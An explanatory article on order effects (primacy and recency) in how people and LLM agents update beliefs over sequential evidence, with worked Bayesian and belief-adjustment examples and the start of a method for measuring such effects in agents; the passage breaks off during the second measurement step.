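# Order effects in how AI agents update on evidence arriving over many turns

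## What an order effect is, and when order should matter

An order effect is a difference in final belief caused only by the order in which a person or AI agent saw the same evidence. Psychologists have studied order effects in people since the 1940s, and researchers who study juries and auditing have tested ways to reduce them. Order effects are now a concern for AI agents too, because agents read documents one after another and then make recommendations.

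Suppose an employee asks an agent whether their company should sign with a new supplier. The agent reads a favourable report, then a critical one, and recommends signing. A colleague asks the same question with the two reports in the opposite order, and the agent recommends waiting. Unless the order carried information about the supplier, at least one of the recommendations does not follow from the evidence.

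In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, Xiao and Yu (2026) created this situation in small fictional worlds with known answers. They gave agents a search tool whose first page always held the same three documents: one supporting the right answer, one supporting a wrong answer, and one neutral. Then they swapped the positions of the two opposing documents. Nine of ten models gave the wrong answer detectably more often when the misleading document came before the accurate one, with increases of 7.6 to 66 percentage points. When Xiao and Yu put the full text of all the evidence in the prompt instead, only one model showed a detectable effect. This change also affected how much text the agents saw and how the remaining documents were arranged, so the comparison cannot show that searching itself causes the difference.

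### What an agent has in front of it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and generates more text. The developer Simon Willison defines an LLM agent as an LLM that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. The model outputs a request for a search or a file, the surrounding software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there.

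A turn is one round of input and output. The context window is all the text the model can refer to while it generates a response, including the response itself. According to *Context windows*, part of Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the input at each turn contains the whole previous conversation plus the new message, and the model's reply becomes part of the next input. OpenAI's *Conversation state* describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". The model carries nothing over by itself, so the software supplies the earlier messages again to continue a conversation. An agent that has just opened its tenth document therefore normally processes the first nine again, word for word.

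A juror can't reread earlier testimony. The Ninth Circuit's model instruction *No Transcript Available to Jury*, for trials in the western United States, tells jurors to decide "based on what you recall of the evidence" and warns that they will have no written transcript. If a juror gives Monday's testimony too little weight on Friday, forgetting is an obvious explanation. It is a much weaker one for an agent that still has the testimony in its context window.

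However, the model may not use all of the available text equally well. Accuracy and recall degrade as the window fills, which Anthropic calls context rot. The model also does not always re-read the full history. When a conversation nears the limit of the window, the software may replace the history with a summary written by the model. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* warns that this step, called compaction, may drop details. After compaction, an agent is more like the juror, because it works from a summary of what it read earlier.

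The context window also holds the agent's own words. If the agent wrote after the first report that the supplier looked sound, that sentence is part of its input when it reads the second report. Jurors also form early opinions, but they don't hear them repeated word for word before each new witness. A commitment is an earlier answer that stays in the context and shapes later answers.

### Primacy, recency and order invariance

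Primacy means that an item carries more weight in the final belief when it comes early than when it comes late, and recency is the reverse. Anchoring overlaps with primacy and means that a final judgment stays too close to a starting value or first hypothesis. Primacy concerns only items that bear on the question, whereas even a number picked at random can anchor a judgment.

Language models show primacy on some tasks and recency on others. In *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025), summaries of several news articles were closest in meaning to whichever article came first. *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for conflicting claims. On commonsense questions, the models' median reliance on a document was 21.7% when the document's claim came before the user's,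 and 35.8% when it came after, right next to the question.

A judge without either tendency is order-invariant, meaning that the final belief depends on the set of evidence and not on its sequence. *Evidence Order Bias*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, treats this as a widely accepted principle of rationality and gives the example of a legal judge, for whom it should not matter which party presents its evidence first. Some statistical methods are order-invariant by construction. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) compared language models with a Gaussian process, a standard method for estimating an unknown function from scattered measurements. When the same measurements were given in different orders, the Gaussian process always reached the same final state, but the language model did not.

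### Bayes' rule and a three-item example

The standard for how far a belief should move is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to follow in odds. If a hypothesis has probability p, its odds are p/(1−p), so a probability of 0.80 is odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio of an item of evidence is how many times more probable that item is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, gives the rule in this form:

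posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

Here the prior odds are the odds before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds after seeing it. If several pieces of evidence are independent of each other given whether the hypothesis is true or false, their likelihood ratios multiply.

An agent might start with even odds that the supplier is sound, then receive three independent pieces of evidence with likelihood ratios of 4, 2 and 1/4. The first two favour the supplier, and the last is the critical report.

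| Step | Favourable items first | Odds | Probability | Critical item first | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 1 | 0.50 | | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | ratio 4 | 4 | 0.80 | ratio 1/4 | 1/4 | 0.20 |
| 2 | ratio 2 | 8 | 0.89 | ratio 4 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | ratio 1/4 | 2 | 0.67 | ratio 2 | 2 | 0.67 |

The two readers disagree sharply after two items (0.89 against 0.50), but both end at 0.67 because multiplication gives the same product in any order.

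Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. The log-odds are the logarithm of p/(1−p), and on this scale each independent item adds a fixed amount:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log ratio 1 + log ratio 2 + log ratio 3

In natural logarithms, the example is 0 + 1.39 + 0.69 − 1.39 = 0.69, which is the logarithm of 2. Probabilities do not add this way. The critical report lowers the probability by 22 points when it comes last and by 30 points when it comes first, even though the reader gives it the same weight both times. Comparing raw changes in probability would therefore suggest an order effect even in a perfect reasoner.

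In the same example, a reader who counts the last item twice shows a real order effect. If the favourable items come first, the final odds are 8 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/2, a probability of 0.33. If the critical item comes first, they are 1 × 2 × 2 = 4, a probability of 0.80. The reader would turn the supplier down in the first case and sign in the second. The order gap measures this difference as the final log-odds when favourable evidence comes first minus the final log-odds when it comes last. Here the gap is −2.08, and a negative gap means recency. A reader who counted the first item twice would end at 0.89 with the favourable items first and 0.33 with the critical item first, a gap of +2.77, which means primacy.

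Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, use the log-odds scale for this purpose. They show a model biological findings one at a time and record each change in log-odds in decibans (ten times the base-10 logarithm of the likelihood ratio). The three items above are worth about +6, +3 and −6 decibans. They also rearrange a fixed set of findings, reasoning that stated probabilities should not change if they behave like beliefs. Among the models they trained for the task, the one with the most accurate forecasts overall had the largest primacy bias, 1.01 decibans. This changes the odds by a factor of about 1.26, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.56. The effect is small, but it shows that a model can be accurate on average and still be affected by the order of the evidence.

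Order effects are one of several symptoms of bad updating, so an agent can be free of them and still be inaccurate. Benjamin repeats an example from the psychologist Ward Edwards in which one urn holds 70% red chips, another holds 30%, and someone draws eight red and four blue chips from an urn chosen at random. The probability that it is the mostly red urn is 97%, but most people's intuitive answer is 70 or 80%. Someone who answered 75% for every possible order of those twelve chips would show no order effect but would still be badly wrong.

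Updating a running belief should also give the same result as re-reading all the evidence. Sarnoff (2025), in *The Structure of Sequential Updating*, calls the relevant property prior sufficiency, meaning that the latest belief summarises the earlier signals, so the next update needs only that belief and the new signal. In the example, a juror who carried forward a correct running belief and an agent that reprocessed the whole file at each turn would both arrive at 0.67.

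### When the sequence is itself evidence

So far the order has carried no information. Sarnoff states the condition through a manager who judges two new workers. Each succeeds at one task and fails at one, in opposite orders. If the results are independent draws from the same distribution given the worker's ability, the manager should think equally well of both. Drop that condition and the order may matter. In general, Bayes' rule has a separate term for it:

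log posterior odds = log prior odds + weight of the contents + weight of the order

The weight of the order is the logarithm of another likelihood ratio, the probability of this ordering of the items if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. When the ratio is 1, the logarithm is zero and the order should not affect the reader's conclusion. The ratio differs from 1 in several ordinary situations.

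#### A later document replaces an earlier one

Suppose the favourable report, with a likelihood ratio of 4, dates from March, and the critical one, with a ratio of 1/4, is a June reassessment that withdraws it. A rational reader who starts at even odds drops the March report and ends at a probability of 0.20. If the favourable report had instead come second and withdrawn the critical one, the reader would end at 0.80. Order should matter here because a withdrawn finding no longer supports any conclusion.

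Designers of automated systems build in rules for replacing old evidence with new. The portfolio system in *When News Gets Old* (2026) keeps the signal from a company's regulatory filing until a newer report arrives, and one version also ignores reports more than eight weeks old. *Agentic Interpretation* (2026), a design for program analysis with language models, suggests that systems which revise their beliefs should track whether each record of evidence is active, superseded or retracted. An agent would be wrong to weigh old and new versions equally, and models do make this mistake. On *AGM-Bench*, a set of 2,400 synthetic reasoning problems, seven models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, tended to retain retracted information over repeated revisions.

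However, the document's date matters here, not its place in the reading order. A reader who opens the June report before the March report should still go with June. Reading order is a legitimate clue to which report is newer only when dates are missing and files usually arrive in the order they were written. Human auditors face the same difficulty, and *“Order Effects” Revisited* tested whether knowing the chronology keeps them from overweighting whatever they read last.

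#### Items depend on each other

Dependence between pieces of evidence changes the intermediate probabilities more often than the final one. Suppose a report has a likelihood ratio of 4 and a news article merely repeats it. Starting from even odds, whichever the reader opens first moves the odds to 4, and the other adds nothing, so the final probability is 0.80 in either order. It is correct to give each document full weight if it is read first and none if it is read second, because the ratio of a dependent item has to account for what the reader already knows. Multiplying 4 by 4 would count the same evidence twice and wrongly give a probability of 0.94.

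Models are prone to that mistake. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1-8B abandoned its initial answer in 67.6% of cases when distinct documents opposed it, and in 76.5% of cases when the opposing documents were paraphrases of a single document. This is double counting, which is an error whatever order the documents arrive in. Avoiding it requires knowing where each report came from. The training method in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) assumes the links between reports and their sources are already known.

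Order can properly change the final belief when it shows who relied on whom. Phillips and Hahn, in *Order Effects in Evidence Chains*, study hearsay, where one witness tells another, and use Bayes' rule to assess what happens when two witnesses of different reliability swap places. Suppose a cautious witness never invents an event but passes on only half of those they see or are told about. A careless witness passes on every event, and also invents one a fifth of the time when there is nothing to pass on. If the cautious witness saw the event and told the careless one, the careless one's report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.2 = 3. If the roles are reversed, the final report has a ratio of 0.5/0.1 = 5, because the cautious witness filters out half of the inventions. Starting from even odds, the reader should believe the story with probability 0.75 in the first case and 0.83 in the second.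 A reader who knows the order in which the story travelled should reach the same belief whichever witness's statement they read first.

#### A source chooses what to reveal first

If the supplier itself sends the documents, its choice of what to send first is evidence about the supplier. Suppose all suppliers eventually send the same kinds of file, but nine in ten sound ones send their audited accounts first and only three in ten shaky ones do. Receiving the accounts first then has a likelihood ratio of 3 in favour of the supplier being sound, even before anyone reads them.

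Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2014), in *Not Only What but Also When*, model a firm's manager who may learn several facts over time and decides when to disclose them. In equilibrium, investors interpret later disclosures more favourably, even though when the manager learns a fact has nothing to do with the firm's value. The investors are correctly allowing for the manager's incentives, but an observer could mistake this for recency bias.

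Search engines rank their results, and on the open web a high rank may indicate quality. This partly defends the agents in Xiao and Yu's experiment, which relied on an often useful cue and had no way to detect that the researchers had set the order themselves. But it justifies only as much extra trust as the ranking's reliability supports, and a jump of 66 points would require an extraordinarily reliable ranking.

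#### The sequence shows a trend

Order should matter when we want to know the present state of something that has changed over time, because the latest evidence bears on that state more directly than older evidence. Suppose a machine passes two tests and fails one. It has probably been repaired if the failure came first, but it has probably broken if the failure came last. Someone who wants to know whether the machine works today should therefore take the order into account, while someone who only wants to know how many tests it passed can ignore it.

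Statisticians call observations exchangeable when every ordering of them is equally probable, so data with a trend are not exchangeable. When observations are exchangeable, a Bayesian's predictions cannot depend on their order. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (2024) connects this fact with a test of language models based on the martingale property. According to *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025), pretrained language models do not in general meet the requirements of exact Bayesian prediction, even on exchangeable data.

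#### The resulting test

An order effect counts as an error only when the order carries no information about the question beyond what the items contain. An experimenter can ensure this by using documents that state their own dates and sources, asking about something that stays fixed while the agent reads, randomizing the order, and telling the agent that the order is random. If the agent's final belief still differs between orders by more than it varies across repeated runs with the same order, the agent has made a mistake. If a supplier's sales team chose the order of documents about its product, the same difference might be good judgment, because their choice could be informative.

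## What predicts primacy or recency in people

In 1946 the psychologist Solomon Asch asked students for their impression of a person described as intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Other students heard the same six words in reverse order and formed a worse impression. Norman Anderson and other psychologists found the same pattern in the 1960s. *Primacy in causal strength judgments* cites these experiments as examples of primacy, because the first adjectives affected judgments most.

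Anderson had also found the reverse. According to Qiao and Lagnado (2025), in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, participants in his 1959 experiment gave successive judgments as prosecution and defence evidence came in, and the later evidence influenced them more. This task differed from Asch's list of adjectives in many ways, including that Anderson's participants stated their beliefs repeatedly, while Asch's students gave one impression at the end.

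Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn built this difference into their belief-adjustment model, published in 1992 in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*. The model is meant to predict when people will show primacy, recency, or no order effect. Accounting researchers used it so much that it has its own literature review, *Belief Revision in Accounting* (2005).

### The updating equation

The belief-adjustment model treats a belief as a number from 0 to 1. People start from their current belief and adjust it when a new item arrives:

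new belief = current belief + weight × (value of the item − reference point)

In Hogarth and Einhorn's symbols:

S(k) = S(k−1) + w(k) × [s(x(k)) − R]

S(k) is the belief after item k, and s(x(k)) is the person's own rating of that item. R is the reference point the person compares that rating with. The belief rises if the rating is above R and falls if it is below.

The weight w(k) follows a contrast rule:

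- for bad news, w(k) = α × S(k−1)
- for good news, w(k) = β × (1 − S(k−1))

Here α and β, which range from 0 to 1, measure the person's sensitivity to bad and good news, respectively. Bad news is weighted in proportion to the current belief, so it lowers a strong belief more than a weak one. Good news raises a strong belief less, because that belief has less room to rise. Ibrahim and Shehata (1993), in *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, describe this as a contrast or surprise effect. For example, a critical report about a supplier is more of a shock to someone who was nearly sure the supplier was sound than to someone who already had doubts.

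The equation has two forms with different reference points. In the evaluation form, people rate an item from −1 to +1 according to whether it counts against the hypothesis or supports it. The reference point is 0, so a favourable item always raises the belief. In the estimation form, the item is a position on the belief scale, from 0 to 1, and the reference point is the current belief, so people move toward the item. If a report scores a supplier at 6 out of 10 (0.6), then under the estimation form it raises the belief of a reader who is at 0.5 and lowers the belief of a reader who is at 0.8.

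### A worked example

Suppose a reader starts at 0.5 and sees two favourable reports, each worth +0.4, and two critical reports, each worth −0.4. The reader uses the evaluation form and is fully sensitive to both kinds of report (α = β = 1).

| Step | Favourable reports first | Belief | Critical reports first | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0.50 | | 0.50 |
| 1 | +0.4 | 0.70 | −0.4 | 0.30 |
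| 2 | +0.4 | 0.82 | −0.4 | 0.18 |
| 3 | −0.4 | 0.49 | +0.4 | 0.51 |
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.30 | +0.4 | 0.70 |

In the left-hand sequence, the first report adds 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The second adds only 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, because the belief is already at 0.70. The first critical report then subtracts 0.82 × 0.4 = 0.33, and the last one lowers the belief from 0.49 to 0.30. The right-hand sequence is the mirror image. The same four reports leave one reader fairly sure the supplier is unsound and the other fairly sure it is sound. The order gap is −1.74, which is strong recency.

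A Bayesian who considered the four reports equally strong would end at 0.5 in either order. The contrast rule departs from Bayes' rule because a report's effect on the log-odds depends on the reader's current belief. The critical report lowers the log-odds by 0.85 if that belief is 0.50, and by 1.55 if it is 0.82.

With only one favourable item of strength p and one critical item of strength n, the final beliefs under the two orders differ by exactly α × β × p × n, whatever the starting belief. Recency should therefore grow when both items are stronger and vanish if the reader ignores either kind of news.

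### Why consistent evidence gives no order effect in the evaluation form

Researchers call a set of evidence consistent if every item points the same way, even if some items are stronger than others. For favourable items it helps to follow the reader's remaining doubt, which is 1 minus the belief. A little algebra turns the updating equation into a multiplication:

new doubt = current doubt × (1 − β × strength of the item)

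When all the items are supportive, their order makes no difference, as with likelihood ratios in Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader's belief starts at 0.5, and they see one item worth +0.4 and another worth +0.2. Each item multiplies the remaining doubt by one minus its strength, which leaves 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.24, so the final belief is 0.76 whichever item comes first. Critical items multiply the belief itself, so their order makes no difference either. Order matters for mixed evidence because supportive items shrink the doubt while critical items shrink the belief, and the result depends on which happens first.

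In the estimation form, however, order can matter even when both scores are above the starting point. Suppose two reports score the supplier at 0.9 and 0.6, and the reader again starts at 0.5 with full sensitivity. If the higher score comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.63, because 0.6 is below the reader's new belief. If the lower score comes first, the belief rises to 0.55 and then to 0.71. This is a recency effect. An experimenter who wants to test the model on consistent evidence therefore has to know which kind of task the participants think they are doing.

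### How the same model produces primacy

So far the equation has produced only recency or no effect. Hogarth and Einhorn allowed for primacy in two ways.

One predictor is the response mode. In step-by-step mode, people adjust their belief after every item, as in the table. In end-of-sequence mode, they can instead anchor on the first item and adjust once for all the rest. Suppose the reader moves to 0.70 after the first favourable report, averages the other three (+0.4, −0.4 and −0.4) to get −0.13, and makes a single adjustment. The final belief is 0.61. With the critical reports first, it would be 0.39. The order gap is about +0.87, which indicates primacy, whereas the same reports gave −1.74 before.

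The other is fading sensitivity. In a long series, people may tire or feel that they already know enough, so α and β shrink with each item. If both fall by 40% per item in the worked example, the reader ends at 0.60 when the favourable reports come first and 0.40 when the critical ones do, which is again primacy. If they fall by only 20% per item, the reader ends at 0.47 and 0.53 respectively, a slight recency effect.

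The model predicts recency for complex tasks when the series is short, whether people report a running opinion or only a final judgment. Qiao and Lagnado explain that combining many complicated items into one final judgment puts a heavy load on memory, so people adjust their opinion after each item even when nobody asks them to report it.

Baird and Zelin (2000) give the full table of predictions in *The Effects of Information Ordering on Investor Perceptions*. They count a series of up to 12 items as short, and they call a task simple if it is familiar and involves little information.

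| Evidence | Simple, end of sequence | Simple, step by step | Complex, end of sequence | Complex, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed, short | Primacy | Recency | Recency | Recency |
| Mixed, long | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |
| Consistent, short | Primacy | None | None | None |
| Consistent, long | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy | Primacy |

Ibrahim and Shehata, and *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990), give a simpler rule that consistent evidence produces no order effect. Both relied on versions that preceded the 1992 paper.

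The table also shows how flexible the model is. "Complex" has no sharp definition, and in the example with fading sensitivity, whether the model predicts primacy or recency can depend on how fast attention declines. A researcher who chose that rate after seeing the data could fit either result. A stricter test would measure the rate separately, for instance by giving people the same item early and late in a series, at points where their current belief is the same.

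### Other explanations

Fading attention can explain primacy without the rest of the belief-adjustment model. If people listen less closely as a list goes on, the first items will count most. Clyde Hendrick and Arthur Costantini tested this in 1970 by having people pronounce each adjective aloud, which forced them to attend to the whole list, and found recency instead of primacy. This is good evidence that fading attention causes much of the primacy in adjective lists, though a list of single words is very different from a file of reports.

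Belief perseverance is a different explanation of primacy, in which people attend to the later items but interpret them in light of what they already believe. In a 1975 experiment, Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard gave people false scores on a judgment task and then told them the scores were invented. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low ones. If perseverance is the cause, making someone read the last report more carefully may not reduce primacy, because a careful reader can also find reasons to dismiss the report.

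Anchoring can also favour whatever comes first. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which people saw an anchor either before or after the information they needed for an estimate. On average, their estimates lay 51% as far from the anchor as the true value did when the anchor came first, and 68% as far when it came afterwards, so the anchor had more influence when it came first.

In the story model, which Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie developed from research on jurors, jurors build a causal narrative of what happened and judge its coherence, rather than keeping a running total of the evidence. Because they judge the finished story, it should make little difference whether the prosecution or the defence goes first. Order can still matter within each side's case. Pennington and Hastie found that jurors reached different decisions when the evidence followed the order of the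 story than when it was arranged by legal issue, because arranging it by issue made the narrative harder to assemble.

Researchers also disagree about whether running judgments produce primacy or recency. Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe Reid Hastie and Bernadette Park's distinction between judgments people form as information arrives and judgments they later construct from memory. Hastie and Park expected primacy from running judgments and recency from memory-based ones, which looks like the reverse of Hogarth and Einhorn's prediction for simple tasks. The two claims may be compatible, because forming a silent impression differs from having to state a number after every item. But a person asked for only one answer may still have formed more than one judgment.

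People's responses also depend on why they think someone is showing them an item. In the weak evidence effect, a weak argument for a conclusion lowers belief in it. Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021) studied this in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, using a game in which two contestants could each reveal one of five hidden sticks. One contestant wanted the judge to decide that the sticks averaged more than five inches, and the other wanted the judge to decide that they averaged less. Of the 723 participants, 67% expected contestants to show their strongest stick. When these participants saw weak evidence, such as a six-inch stick from the contestant arguing for "longer", their average belief in that contestant's side fell to 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The remaining participants' average stayed at 50.1.

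The evaluation form of the belief-adjustment model can't produce that drop, because its reference point is 0, so a favourable item always raises belief. To produce the drop, the model needs a higher reference point, such as the evidence the reader expected. The drop is arguably good reasoning, since a contestant with a nine-inch stick would have shown it.

### Tests of the response mode

Qiao and Lagnado ran the most direct comparison of step-by-step and end-of-sequence judgment. They wrote a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English solicitor whose conviction for murdering her two baby sons was overturned in 2003. Each of 159 participants read four pieces of prosecution evidence and four pieces of defence evidence, seeing all of one side's evidence before the other's. The step-by-step group gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every piece, and the end-of-sequence group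 did so only after each set of four.

In the step-by-step group, the average final probability of guilt was 0.67 when the prosecution evidence came last and 0.48 when it came first. With guilt as the hypothesis, these averages give an order gap of about −0.79. The verdicts also differed by order. In the end-of-sequence group, neither the probabilities nor the verdicts differed detectably by order.

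This supports the belief-adjustment model for step-by-step judgment but not for end-of-sequence judgment. A criminal case is a complex task, so Hogarth and Einhorn would predict recency in both groups. Qiao and Lagnado suggest that the end-of-sequence participants may have built a story instead, though they did not design the experiment to decide between the two theories. The end-of-sequence group also gave a judgment midway, so the experiment compared eight judgments with two.

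In a second study, Qiao and Lagnado had 93 people judge the first side's evidence piece by piece and the second side's evidence all at once. If people overweight late evidence only because they judge it piece by piece, recency should disappear. The final ratings were 60.7% when the prosecution came last and 55.4% when it came first, a difference that was not statistically significant. However, the study was small, and its data are still compatible with a recency effect of up to about 15 points. Judging the late evidence as a block therefore probably weakens recency, but the study doesn't show that it removes it.

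Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty and if the defendant were innocent, and used the answers to calculate what Bayes' rule implied for each person. In the step-by-step group, the stated beliefs did not differ significantly from the Bayesian predictions at any single stage, but did differ across all the stages together. The lack of a difference at single stages seems odd given the 19-point order effect, since Bayes' rule gives the same result whatever order the evidence comes in. A plausible explanation is that the order effect arose when people judged the strength of each item, because their judgment depended on what came before it, and that they then combined the items reasonably well.

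In the end-of-sequence group, people who read the prosecution evidence first ended at 0.50, while their own answers implied 0.63. So this group, which showed no order effect, was no more Bayesian than the other.

Other experiments also find recency in step-by-step judgment. In *Examining the Effects of Presentation Patterns, Orders, and Information Types*, Almilia, Hartono and colleagues (2013) asked people to value a company's shares after good and bad news, and found recency when participants revised the price after each item. The study had only 43 participants in four conditions, so it adds little on its own. In *Time for an update*, Schreiner et al. (2024) showed people a series of fictitious study results about a hypothesis and found that they gave the most recent study more weight than the earlier ones.

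The belief-adjustment model predicts primacy for short, simple tasks with one judgment at the end. Baird and Zelin tested this with 92 part-time MBA students, who read a company president's letter containing six positive and six negative statements. On a seven-point scale, students who read the good news first rated the company's past performance at 4.04, compared with 3.77 for those who read the bad news first. The ratings for its future prospects were 3.59 and 3.35. Both differences are in the predicted direction but small. Baird and Zelin used one-tailed tests, which count only differences in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the result for past performance would not be significant at the 5% level.

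Research on legal judgments as a whole is more mixed. Qiao and Lagnado cite older experiments in which the side that went first had the advantage, and a larger number in which later evidence had more influence. Some of the latter found recency even though participants gave only one judgment, at the end. The direction matters in practice because English defendants may make the final argument before the verdict, while American prosecutors usually get a final rebuttal.

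### Tests with consistent evidence and long series

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts no order effect when evidence is consistent. This prediction is unusually precise, which makes it a good test of the model. Almilia and colleagues cite two early studies that support it, including the 1990 study of auditors. They also cite a comparison of four theories of belief revision, in which only Hogarth and Einhorn's model matched both the direction and the size of auditors' revisions.

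Tubbs, Gaeth and colleagues (1993), in *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence*, found less support for the model. They compared groups of people who saw evidence in different orders, and they also had the same people judge several combinations of evidence. As the model predicts, inconsistent evidence produced recency, and the effect was larger when the two items were further apart in value. The recency persisted even after training in the task. But in the experiment where the same people judged several combinations, the distance between the two items mattered most, whether or not they pointed the same way, so a strong and a weak favourable item could also produce recency.

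This result contradicts the evaluation form of the model, which the experiment was supposed to test. It resembles the estimation form, where a score of 0.6 lowers a belief of 0.7. People may have been averaging the items, although the researchers expected them to add the items up. A second favourable report that is weaker than the first would then lower the average.

The length of a series doesn't reliably predict the direction of the order effect. The model predicts primacy in long series because people become less sensitive to new items. But in experiments with nonprofessional investors, ten good disclosures followed by ten bad ones, or the reverse, produced weak recency, and twenty of each produced strong recency. Gelardi (2010), in *Information Quantity and Order in Students' Tax Research Judgements*, questioned whether recency in short series carries over to longer ones, and gave students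 four, eight or twelve pieces of information to test this.

The meta-analysis *Predicting Serial Position Effects* also undermines key assumptions of the belief-adjustment model. It compared belief adjustment in intelligence analysis and other settings, and found no compelling evidence that order affects intelligence analysis differently. Order effects likely depended on the volume and type of information, whether people had to rely on recall, and whether they were accountable for their judgment.

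### Most people may show no order effect

All of these experiments compare averages, which can hide large differences between people. Sarnoff avoided this by giving each participant several orders of the same evidence. Participants used four signals to guess which of two states was true, and reported a belief after each signal. Each signal was correct 60% or 80% of the time, depending on the group. In the important sequences, three signals agreed and one conflicted, and Sarnoff varied the position of the conflicting signal.

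Only a quarter to a third of participants showed order dependence, but their final beliefs were 25.3 to 56.9 percentage points lower when the conflicting signal came last, and they often favoured the wrong state even though three of the four signals supported the other. If signals are right 80% of the time, the correct belief in a state after three signals for it and one against is 94%.

A few people with large effects can produce a moderate average. If a third of people shift by 57 points and the rest don't shift, the average shift is 19 points, the same as the difference Qiao and Lagnado found. Their participants may not have divided this way, since the tasks were very different, but the average alone can't rule it out.

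Sarnoff's results also allow a closer check of the contrast rule. With items worth 0.4 and a starting belief of 0.5, the evaluation form predicts that the final belief will fall each time the conflicting signal moves later, from 0.79 when it comes second to 0.70 when it comes third and 0.54 when it comes last. Sarnoff's order-dependent participants instead showed one large drop when the conflicting signal came last and essentially no difference between the earlier positions. They overreacted to a conflicting signal and then recovered as soon as another signal arrived.

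A more basic problem is that the belief-adjustment equation assumes prior sufficiency. Apart from fading sensitivity, the path to the current belief shouldn't affect the next update. Sarnoff tested this by giving the same participants single updates from a stated starting belief. Someone who had reached, say, 80% from earlier signals could then be compared with the same person told to start at 80%. The two updates should be identical, but they differed by as much as 15 points. Among the order-dependent participants, a conflicting fourth signal left beliefs 12 points lower in the sequence than in the matching single update. The overreaction therefore depends partly on the preceding run of agreeing signals, not just on the strength of the current belief as the contrast rule holds.

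Sarnoff suggests that people reconsider all the signals each time, for example by looking at how often each type has appeared. Beliefs rose by 4 to 10 points after further signals that cancelled out, even after Sarnoff accounted for differences in the starting belief. Such updating is closer to that of an agent that reprocesses its whole context at every turn than to that of one that carries forward a single number.

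### Predictions to test on language models

Researchers can turn these theories into predictions about language models, although the psychological causes may not carry over. The prediction that complexity produces recency is the most doubtful, because it depends on limits of human memory. Each prediction below assumes that the order of the evidence carries no information and that the agent knows this.

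1. With a short series of mixed evidence, asking for a belief after every item should produce a negative order gap. Asking once at the end should produce a positive gap if the task is simple, according to Hogarth and Einhorn, or a gap near zero if the model behaves as the story model describes.
2. If the evidence is complex, the belief-adjustment model predicts recency in both response modes. The story model predicts that swapping the two sides will matter less than scrambling the events within each side's account.
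3. Reordering strong and weak items that all favour the same conclusion should change nothing under the evaluation form. If Tubbs and colleagues are right, it should produce recency that grows with the difference in strength.
4. The same critical document should reduce the log-odds more when the current belief is strong. Under the contrast rule, it shouldn't matter whether the agent reached that belief by reading documents or received it in the prompt. Sarnoff's results suggest that it will.
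5. When one document conflicts with three others, the contrast rule predicts that the final belief will fall gradually as the conflicting document moves later. Sarnoff's results predict a sudden drop only when it comes last.
6. Lengthening the series should shift the order gap toward primacy if sensitivity fades. The investor experiments suggest that it could instead make recency stronger.
7. A small average gap may come from a minority of models, cases or runs with very large gaps, so experimenters should examine the whole distribution as well as the mean.

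## How to measure order effects in an agent

An experimenter can test these predictions by giving an agent the same evidence in different orders and comparing its final beliefs. The comparison can be misleading if the order itself carries information, or if the agent's answers vary just as much when the order stays the same. The five steps below guard against both problems.

### Step 1: Choose the items and measure each one alone

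A test of order effects needs a question with a fixed answer, such as whether a supplier met its delivery targets last year, and several short, dated and sourced reports that bear on it. No report should replace, repeat or refer to another. A phrase like "the previous report" changes its meaning when the reports are reordered. Existing test sets often contain such phrases. *Same Evidence, Different Answer* (Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli, 2026) audited 18 models that handle text and images, and had to drop 52 of the 70 questions in one image set because the wording referred to an image's position.

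The words that introduce each report should also stay the same. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) gave models a description of a scene and a statement about it, then added a sentence that made the statement more or less likely. Introducing that sentence with "Someone said that" instead of "Here is something else you learned" detectably reduced the average shift in 13 of 15 model setups, by 2.0 to 8.9 percentage points. If an experimenter presented the first report as fact and later ones as claims, the result could look like primacy.

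The next step is to measure each report's effect alone. The evaluator asks the model for a probability with no reports, asks again in a new conversation with one report, and subtracts the first log-odds from the second. Jhang also used separate calls for the two answers, so the first could not influence the second. If a model starts at even odds, four reports have average effects of +1.0, +0.8, −0.6 and −0.4, and the model adds these effects, it will end at log-odds of +0.8, a probability of 0.69, in every order.

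### Step 2: Present the set in several orders

The simplest design uses two orders, one with the favourable reports first and one exactly reversed. This gives a strong contrast between primacy and recency, but it can miss a model that overweights both ends and neglects the middle, because reversal only swaps the ends. Rotation, which repeatedly moves the first report to the end, puts every report in every position but keeps most adjacent reports together. Random orders vary both the positions and the neighbours. A good design uses the reversed pair to measure the order gap and random orders to estimate the weight of each position.

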